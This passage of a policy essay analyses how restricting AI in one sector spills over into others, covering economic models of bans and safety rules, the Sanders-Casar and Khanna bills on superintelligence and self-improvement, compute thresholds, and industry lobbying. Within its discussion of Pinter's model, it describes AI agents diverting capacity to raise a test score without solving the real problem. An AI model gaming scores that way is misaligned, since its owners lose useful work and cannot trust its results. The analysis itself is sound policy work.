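Even if the unrestricted sector rose to 100 while the restricted one stayed at 1, total output would still be below 2 under the harmonic mean. If the unrestricted sector were at 10, lifting the ban and letting the other sector reach 10 too would add 8.2 to output, compared with 4.5 under the simple average. Models that leave out such bottlenecks therefore also understate how much output long bans forgo. But a disaster in an essential sector would also reduce output in everything that depends on it. If the unrestricted sector were at 10 and a disaster cut the other to 0.5, output would fall to 0.95 under the harmonic mean but only to 5.25 under the average. A government might therefore have good reason to restrict AI in running the electricity grid, but also more reason to end the restriction as soon as it safely could.

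Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the technology's dangers equally fast however many sectors use it. If people instead learn about the dangers by using the technology, the case for keeping every sector out is weaker. A government then has a reason to set up a sandbox, allowing trials in a few sectors where a mistake would do little harm. If early use itself makes a disaster more likely, the case for restrictions is stronger.

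In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that learning can come from both use and the passage of time. They conclude that a regulator who wants the best guarantee against the worst case should cap the speed at which a company scales up a technology, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Because such a cap applies regardless of the technology's purpose, it would avoid some arguments over whether a product belongs to a restricted sector, but it would slow harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

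Several other omissions make restrictions look less attractive than they are. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is neutral towards risk, so a small chance of a huge loss counts for no more than a certain loss of the same average size. A more cautious society would wait longer. They also assume that money and engineers don't move from a banned sector to the permitted ones, which leaves out the possible benefits of such a move. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a related trade-off, in which companies must divide computing power between advancing the leading models and learning how to make them safe. A ban that freed computing power could therefore reduce the danger in other uses, if companies spent it on safety research.

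### Rules for model makers and for application builders

A government can also let a sector use AI but require its products to be safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make products less safe if it applies only to the companies that build applications.

The economic model has a general-purpose developer, which makes a base AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one use. The developer first brings the product to safety level β₀, at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises safety to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². Customers pay β₁ for the finished product, and the two companies share this revenue. These are the simplest cost and revenue terms in the economic model.

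If the companies split the revenue equally and face no rules, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer maximises 0.5 × (β₀ + 0.25) − β₀² by choosing β₀ = 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49. The developer can then stop spending on safety, because the law forces the specialist to meet that level. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.0049, so it stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

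That fall is trivial, but the same formulas also give larger ones. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to spend nothing, and the product ends up exactly at the minimum, so a minimum just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer does better by continuing as before. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the developer pushes so much of the cost onto the specialist that the specialist's profit falls to zero.

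Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find that rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not reach this outcome through a promise alone, because without a legal requirement the specialist would profit from cutting its own spending once the developer had paid for its part.

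A safety rule for one application can also affect one that no rule covers, because both use the same base model. The next table extends the example to two specialists, one medical and one in retail, each of which splits its revenue equally with the developer. The figures are calculated from the economic model's formulas and are not reported by Laufer and colleagues.

| Rule | Developer's safety level, β₀ | Medical product | Retail product |
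|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Medical product must reach 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Medical product must reach 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Ban on the medical product | 0.25 | none | 0.50 |
| Medical product must reach 0.90 and base model 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Here even the strict medical rule makes the retail product a third less safe. The developer no longer needs to improve the base model for its medical customers, so it makes only the improvements its retail customers will pay for. A ban has the same effect on the retail product, because it removes the medical customers' demand. A requirement for the base model prevents this loss of safety.

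The evidence for backfiring is entirely theoretical. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, but neither version measures how real companies responded to a rule. The main results concern one developer and one specialist. A developer with competitors might lose customers if it stopped spending on safety, which would weaken the effect. The model also assumes that customers can judge safety and will pay for it. The less they pay for safety compared with performance, the narrower the range of weak rules that backfire, and a developer whose customers pay nothing for safety has no voluntary safety spending to cut.

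The model also measures safety on a single scale, as though a developer and a hospital software company could do the same work. Some safety work belongs to only one of them. A developer can remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a base model, for example, but only the hospital software company can check that its software reads patient records correctly. A rule about patient records would therefore give the developer little chance to shift its own safety work to that company.

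### When prices connect two sectors

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, adds a link that Acemoglu and Lensman leave out, in which restricting AI in one sector changes prices and therefore how AI behaves in another. In this model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents that pursue partly profit and partly a score the owners don't value, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the real problem. An agent can raise that score by diverting capacity from useful work. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

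Pinter's example has two sectors, software and consumer devices, and people need both products. When device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, but their agents also divert more capacity. Software becomes relatively scarce, which raises its price. Useful work in software then earns more, so agents there divert less. In the numerical example, the improvement in software can outweigh the deterioration in devices, leaving the whole economy safer and better off.

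A tax on AI capacity can therefore help one sector and harm the other. A regulator who looked only at the device makers would see their agents misusing capacity and might reasonably tax it. The tax would make devices scarcer and software cheaper relative to devices, which would give software agents less reason to do useful work.

This is a single numerical example, chosen to show that the effect is possible, and it is little evidence of how often the effect would occur. The effect works through the prices of finished products, so the example does not capture the loss of a shared base model or of the revenue that pays for one. The effect also requires the two products to be hard to substitute for each other. If customers could easily replace software with devices, software would not become valuable enough to keep its agents at work, and adding AI to the device sector would no longer reduce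 the total capacity that agents divert.

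## Writing a narrow ban into law

A law that restricts one use of AI has to be worded so that courts can apply it to products that don't exist yet. If the law specifies a use, a company can build the same system and state a different purpose. If it specifies an ability, it also covers people whose systems have that ability but who never misuse it. If it specifies a type of model, companies will design their models to fall outside the definition.

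A ban that names an input can cover both too much and too little. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. A cloud company that serves hospitals might have to delay its expansion, while an AI company could keep automating its research in the data centres it already has.

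### Task-specific and general-purpose systems

Legislators often use one definition of AI for two different kinds of system. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, distinguish the two by how developers build them. A task-specific system learns from labelled examples to predict one thing, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. A general-purpose system learns from a broad exercise, such as filling in missing words, and can then do many jobs it wasn't trained for.

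Task-specific systems are easier to regulate because their purpose is known. To test a system that assesses loan applications, an inspector can give it past applications it has never seen, compare its predictions with what the borrowers did, and check whether it treats some groups worse than others. Another inspector with the same data should get the same result. There is no such test for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and repair code. These uses raise different concerns, such as unsuitable stories, leaked client information and security flaws. What they have in common is technical, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. These features are easy to measure but are poor indicators of any particular harm, so rules based on them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

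Some American bills confuse predictive and generative AI. Wang and colleagues point to a New York bill that defined AI as a system able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its rules against stealing a model's numerical settings were clearly meant for generative models. A New Mexico bill had the opposite fault. It covered systems that generate content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which a lender can list for a credit score but a chatbot's maker cannot list for a reply.

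Wang and colleagues recommend that laws target uses and their effects, and rely on technical thresholds sparingly. This is good advice for lending or hiring, where a regulator already oversees the people who use the system. It helps less when the feared harm comes from a model's general ability. If the worry is that a model could design its own successor, that use would take place inside the company that made the model, rather than at a bank or employer that a regulator already oversees.

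The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The last phrase means that a developer cannot escape the rules for general models by selling its chatbot as an accounting tool. Similarly, Wang and colleagues still count a general model as general after someone has fine-tuned it for one job.

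### A use that separates well

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is much easier to write than a ban on automated AI research. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban, an amendment to the AI Act, had started to apply. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material as well as fake nudes of real people. Very few harmless products need to make such pictures. People working on medical scans or translation don't depend on these apps for money, data or code, so the ban should barely affect other uses.

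General image models make a narrow ban hard to write. A model that can change the clothes in a holiday photograph can probably also remove them, unless its developer prevents this. A law against the ability would therefore outlaw most good image editors, while a law against apps advertised for the purpose would miss a general model that does the same thing on request. A sensible law would let developers keep the general model but require them to take reasonable steps to stop it from producing the forbidden pictures. They can train the model to refuse such requests and run a classifier on each picture before the user sees it.

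This kind of classification is easier than detecting hackers, because the forbidden result is visible in the picture. But the picture doesn't show whether the person consented, so the classifier will sometimes block a film studio that has an actor's permission. Blocking also fails when a developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. For those models, the authorities would have to pursue whoever offers the altered version.

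A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) lacks these advantages because the forbidden work produces no distinctive picture or product that an official could recognise.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines three restrictions of different breadth. The narrowest is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the term means a system that either outperforms people in most domains or mental tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of power. The second is a pause on systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train, which would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or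 sell such systems. The third is a ban on systems with "precursor" traits.

The definition of superintelligence was wider when the sponsors announced the bill at the start of September. The summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Suppose a model beats people at 40 of 100 kinds of mental work, equals them at 30 and is worse at the rest. The September summary would probably have covered this model, but the bill as introduced would not, because the model does not beat people at most of the tasks. Even under the later wording, coverage depends heavily on which tasks are chosen and on whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert.

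Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the proposal on the day it was announced, before the full text was out. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a pause of some years. He objected that the ban would be permanent and would bind only the United States, and the change in the definition does not address either objection.

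The precursor clause matters most for recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that Reason reports appears once in the bill, without a definition. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and this would include deployment inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

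All of these abilities have ordinary uses. Much of the knowledge a model needs to help design vaccines would also be useful to a weapons designer. Security staff need a model that can break into their own systems, and any model that can write good fiction can write a convincing lie. An agent that saves a new tool for later use has arguably modified its own functions. The ban's reach would depend heavily on how a court read "could lead to". If the six traits are only examples, the ban could spread to other abilities, since almost any advance in AI might eventually lead to superintelligence.

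Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, described earlier, also applies to the hacking trait, because the sponsors said those models can already break into computers. Reason allows that people could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, but adds that "automate" has no such qualifier.

The word "greatly" would be hard to apply even with perfect measurements, because the acceleration depends on the laboratory as well as the model. Suppose a model makes programming ten times faster and does nothing else. In a laboratory where programming takes up 40 per cent of researchers' time, 100 hours of work shrink to 64, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Where programming takes up 80 per cent, 100 hours shrink to 28, and research goes about 3.6 times as fast. The same model might therefore have the forbidden capacity in one laboratory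 but not in another. An evaluator could avoid this by using a standard set of research tasks, but Wang and colleagues warn that scores on such tests often poorly predict how a general model performs in real work.

The sponsors reach so far because a ban that applied only once a system could overthrow humanity would come too late to be enforced, so the law has to act on abilities that appear earlier. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

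On this view, the sponsors may want to cover today's leading models, and Reason has described the bill's purpose more than found a mistake in it. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The two aims are compatible only if the breakthroughs come from specialised models such as AlphaFold. Medical researchers who use the best general models would lose those models.

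### Khanna's bill and Casar's "skinny" one

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursive self-improvement, as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Stan reports that the ban would lift only after an agency "approves the activity". This wording suggests that the act would regulate what a model does, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would regulate what a model could do. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. A rule about what models do needs an arrangement like this because outsiders cannot observe their behavior.

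The two bills also treat individuals differently. Khanna's bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards and on people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The Sanders and Casar bill carries up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. When a definition is vague and the penalty is prison, a careful company will also avoid some work that the ban allows.

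| Proposal | What it would forbid | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, any system with a precursor trait, and work on systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Superintelligence permanently; the pause on large systems until the new department has staff and rules | Introduced on 23 September 2026; not law |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves recursively, or change their own objectives or controls | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Khanna announced a plan to introduce it in late September 2026 |
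| Casar's "skinny bill" | Unrestrained RSI | Until there is "better control on the situation" | An idea for the next Congress, raised in November 2026 |

Cappelletti thinks the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Casar hopes that a bill on RSI alone might win some Republican votes, and such a bill could probably find support. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants legislators to confront superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

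A shorter bill would not necessarily be narrower. If Casar copied the larger bill's wording into his skinny bill but kept only the first precursor trait, the skinny bill would still forbid anyone from possessing a model that can greatly accelerate AI research.

### A coding assistant sold to banks

Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model into a coding assistant, and training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in all. Banks buy the assistant to repair their payment software. An AI laboratory buys the same product and uses it to write code for training its next model.

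The ban on superintelligence would probably not cover the assistant. It writes code very well, but the definition covers only systems that beat people in most domains. But the developer could not be sure, because the assistant is marketed for coding and runs on a general model that may also be good at law, mathematics and medicine. A test of the assistant would have to include those subjects.

The precursor clause is a much bigger problem for the banks. The laboratory's experience is evidence that the assistant can accelerate AI research, and the clause concerns what a system can do, regardless of how a customer uses it. A bank that had never trained a model would therefore possess a forbidden system and deploy it internally. If the assistant can also find and exploit flaws in payment software, the hacking trait might apply as well. The bank's managers could say they did not know about these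 capabilities, but that defence would weaken once the developer published test results showing them.

Under the pause on large systems, the developer would have to stop work on any version at or above the threshold and later obtain a charter. If training had taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the pause would not apply, but the assistant would be nearly as capable and the precursor clause would still cover it.

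Khanna's proposal should not affect the banks, because their copies of the assistant only improve payment software. The laboratory's position is less clear. Its engineers ask for code, read it and decide which experiments to run, so they are using the assistant as a tool. If they gradually let it choose the experiments too, at some point the laboratory would have a model that improves its successor, and the summary of the bill does not define that point.

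| Rule | A bank repairing payment software | A laboratory writing training code |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Ban on systems with a precursor trait | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Pause on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | Keeps today's version but may wait for the next | The same |
| Khanna's ban on self-improving models | Not covered | Depends on how much the engineers still decide |
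| Ban on any use of AI in AI research | Not covered | Covered |

### Banning the activity or the ability

A ban on the activity inside laboratories would affect far fewer users than a ban on the ability. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations use a strong coding model, and 10 of them would use it for forbidden research. A ban on the ability takes the model away from all 1,000 and stops 9 of the 10, because evaluators can test a model directly. A ban on the activity leaves the other 990 organisations alone, but inspectors discover only 6 of the 10. The ban on the ability prevents three more violations, but 330 harmless users lose the model for each extra violation prevented.

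That burden is far too heavy if a violation means a slightly faster product launch, but it may be worth accepting if a violation could mean losing control of an AI system, as the sponsors fear. The choice between the two kinds of ban therefore depends much more on how bad one undetected violation would be than on how well the law is worded.

The activity ban can also catch research that the ability ban misses. A laboratory might link several weaker tools, one to write code, one to schedule experiments and one to read the results. No single tool could greatly accelerate research, but together they might. An evaluator who tested each tool separately would pass them all, while a ban on the research itself would cover the combined system. However, an activity ban allows powerful models to exist, so a thief or foreign buyer who obtained one could start the forbidden research immediately.

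Legislators would still have to define the forbidden activity. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to explain an error message. A rule against research without human approval would be easy to satisfy without careful review, since one employee could approve 1,000 experiments in an eight-hour day by spending just under 30 seconds on each. Legislators could require the approver to understand the experiment and be able to reject it, but then an inspector would have to judge how carefully people review experiments. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let evaluators request figures on how much work is completed without human review. Those figures would help, though companies would have an incentive to count a glance as a review.

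### Stopping general systems and keeping narrow ones

Some campaigners avoid having to define research by trying to stop the largest general systems altogether and leaving narrow ones alone. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, does not want to restrict image classifiers in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* applies the pause to models that meet any one of three conditions: more than 10¹² parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or abilities that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4's.

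The group deliberately leaves "narrow" and "general" undefined. It worries that a sufficiently powerful narrow model would develop general abilities to do its one job better, as language models did when they learned to predict the next word. Its example is an image generator so good that it can produce a picture of working computer code. Another reason to avoid the word "narrow" is that exempting narrow models would give every developer a commercial incentive to claim the label, including for products like the coding assistant for banks. The European definition reduces this risk because it applies regardless of how a company markets the model, but officials would still have to decide how many tasks make a "wide range".

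PauseAI's conditions on size and computing power leave little room for interpretation, but they do cover some narrow models. One hoped-for result of pausing only RSI, described earlier, is that companies would spend the entire budget of a leading model on a biology model. Training it would take far more than 10²⁵ operations, so both PauseAI's rule and the Sanders and Casar pause would block it, even if it knew little about anything else. PauseAI would let regulators approve certain training runs, which might allow the biology model, but its developer would have to show that it was safe before training it.

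The condition on abilities is out of date because many models that are small by today's standards are now better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Read literally, the condition would cover most new general models, including some that a hobbyist can run at home. PauseAI concedes that a cap on abilities is tricky to enforce because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

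Another way to keep existing benefits is to draw the line by date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI's abilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. The institute is one of the groups that Khanna consulted for his bill. Under such a freeze, a court does not need to decide whether a familiar product is narrow, because the product is allowed if people already use it safely. A hospital, for example, could keep its present software but could not count on getting anything that depends on a better general model.

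### What an inspector can check

Limits on computing power are popular with legislators because large training runs are hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations take about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. That requires a large building and a lot of electricity, and the chips come from a few suppliers whose sales governments can track. PauseAI also supports a pause on better training methods but expects it to be harder to enforce, "because hardware is easier to trace than software".

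Computing power is a poor measure of RSI, though. Researchers test improvements to training methods on small models, so a company could run 100 automated experiments of 10²³ operations each, all a hundred times below the threshold. The limit would apply only when the company used what it had learned to train a large model. The pause would also ban a model trained with 10²⁵ operations even if the company had used no automated research to build it.

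A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a little over 10²⁴ in four. Legislators already disagree by a factor of ten about where to set the threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a year before the Sanders and Casar bill, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. It defines an advanced system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That protects companies from a regulator who keeps widening the law, but the definition may change more slowly than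 the technology.

An inspector who could see the training data and practice tasks could check compliance with a narrow ban much more precisely. Forbidden tasks may be relatively easy to find. If 1 per cent of the tasks in a training run teach AI research, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one task in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 3 per cent, but so few tasks would probably teach the model less.

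The harder part is recognizing a forbidden task in the sample. An exercise in speeding up matrix multiplication, for example, is useful for both weather forecasting and training AI models. A strict reading of the ban would cover much of numerical programming, while a lenient one would allow the skills that AI research needs most. Even an inspector who classified every task correctly would miss abilities that come from sources other than the tasks themselves. A model can learn a skill from a stronger model's corrections, as in the distillation experiments described earlier, so the inspector would also have to ask which model had corrected the work.

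Companies also have to show the inspector the real data. In one possible check, the company makes a tamper-proof record of its data during training, and the inspector picks a short stretch to rerun to see whether it produces the same model. Such methods are immature for the largest models. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to speed up the development of verification technology as part of a strategy for automated AI research, and to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. It also wants the strategy to accelerate defensive and commercial uses of AI, which regulators cannot separate from other uses by limiting computing power alone.

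A law could combine the two methods, using computing power to determine which companies must admit inspectors and the forbidden activity to determine what those companies may not do. The threshold could then be set low and adjusted often, because a company that crossed it by accident would face an inspection but could continue its permitted work. To catch automated research made up of small experiments, the law would have to count a company's total computing power, since no single run would cross the threshold. Khanna's combination of licences and resident auditors is the closest of the three American proposals to this design. It would spare the banks and most chemists, but it would also put government-approved auditors permanently inside private research laboratories, with access to the companies' most valuable secrets. The auditors would still have to decide when an engineer has stopped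 directing the work.

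## How spillover arguments are used in lobbying

Legislators who draft an AI restriction soon hear from the people it would hurt, who rarely talk only about their own losses. A developer facing a new duty will warn that it would also hurt start-ups, hospitals and the whole country. The warning may be right, because AI applications share models, money and staff. But the developer would probably give the same warning if it were wrong, so legislators need another way to check it.

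### The main arguments against restrictions

The broadest argument is that a rule aimed at one danger will discourage all kinds of AI work. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, relied heavily on this argument. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse, such as chemical or biological attacks. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of organisations and individuals warned that the bill would have a "chilling effect" on AI research in California and perhaps across the United States.

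This argument is most convincing for open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. Developers cannot control what others do with a published model, so they may stop publishing if they are liable for misuse. Start-ups, universities and safety researchers would then lose access to models they had not misused. Uncertainty can discourage work further, as it apparently did in American stem-cell research in 2001, although that field later recovered.

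A second argument is that limits on models will delay cures. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole made it in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023). They were replying to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. All three had served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission that visited the Cleveland Clinic and heard about using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. They wrote that pausing AI "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances".

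General models are a better example than diagnostic tools, many of which are small specialised systems that such a pause would not affect. Medical researchers use general models to write code and search the literature, so delaying a better model could slow work on many diseases at once. If Amodei's forecast about cures is right, even a short delay would lead to many avoidable deaths.

Other critics want governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether an ability does harm depends on context that a model usually lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for an honest sales campaign or for phishing, which tricks people into giving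 up their passwords. If its developer makes it refuse, honest marketers lose a tool, while criminals get around the refusal by describing the task differently. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen suspicious orders whether or not the customer used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that limits on models take tools away from defenders, who can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Such limits can also fail suddenly. If a country relies on a few companies to keep a dangerous ability to themselves, one leak or one cheaper training method could end that protection and leave the country with no other.

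*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two researchers, cites encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is a good example of a rule against one use threatening many others, but one success cannot show that every dual-use technology will turn out as well.

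AI companies have made a similar case for their own reasons. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate companies that build on general-purpose models rather than those that make them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a model's maker cannot manage the risks of every product built on it. But they want developers to disclose more about high-stakes systems and reject the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed.

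The fourth argument is that a slowdown at home would benefit rivals abroad. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole warned that if only democracies halted, they could lose some of their advantages over China, and noted that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons. AI's general-purpose nature strengthens the argument, because if medicine, software and defence all depend on the same few models, a country that falls behind in making those models could fall behind in all three.

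However, a country can use models it did not build. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding's research showing that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that this strongly affects their growth and power. A country could therefore lose its lead in models and still have the best AI-equipped hospitals. An army, though, would be unwise to depend on a rival's model.

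The argument that rivals would overtake America during a pause also weakens the argument that a pause would hold back cures. If Chinese laboratories would build the paused models anyway, they could find some of the drugs that American laboratories would not. Anyone who makes both arguments has to explain why laboratories able to overtake America would be too slow or too secretive to help American patients.

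### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The coalition pointed out a real flaw in this threshold. If a company trains a model for $120 million and computing costs fall by a quarter over the next six months, a competitor can then train an equally capable model for $90 million, which the bill would not cover. But falling costs would soon put models of any given ability below the threshold, which weakens the coalition's own warning that the bill would gradually phase out open-source models "near today's frontier".

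The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and would "stifle positive U.S. advancements". OpenAI (2024) sent its objections to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also quoted Rep. Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

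Those two warnings are hard to reconcile. A company would withhold its models from California only if the law applied to models released there, and then moving its engineers to Texas would not exempt it. It would also have to give up its Californian customers, which few large developers could afford. Kwon did not estimate how many engineers would leave or how much innovation would slow.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon's main complaint was indeed about who should regulate. He argued that federal agencies have the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He accepted that states could pass targeted laws on deepfakes and hiring bias. Unlike SB 1047, which would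 have bound OpenAI, such laws would mostly bind the people who use a model.

That division suited OpenAI, but it is also defensible, because an employer knows how it chooses job applicants and OpenAI usually does not. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some of the bill's opponents were self-interested companies, while others were scholars and advocates of progress who thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can check either side's predictions.

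### Overriding state laws

After SB 1047, the industry's allies turned to pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November Republican lawmakers were again promoting similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

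The next attempt came in June 2026, when Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft bill. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

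Supporters of pre-emption have a good spillover argument. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and training a separate one for each state would be far too expensive. The strictest state's rule on training would therefore apply in practice to everyone, including people who could not vote for the legislators who wrote it. Rules on use spread much less, because an employer can follow Colorado's hiring rules in Colorado and ignore them in Ohio.

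This is a reason to let Congress regulate development and leave most uses to the states, but not to leave development unregulated. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, it removes their protection along with the conflict between states.

Supporters and opponents of stricter rules have both spent heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give the money to candidates. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

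| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Some of its backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, whose gifts to an associated nonprofit may not go to elections; Dario Amodei, with $1 million |
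| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The most prominent target was Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

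Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters opposed regulation. In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the cycle, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

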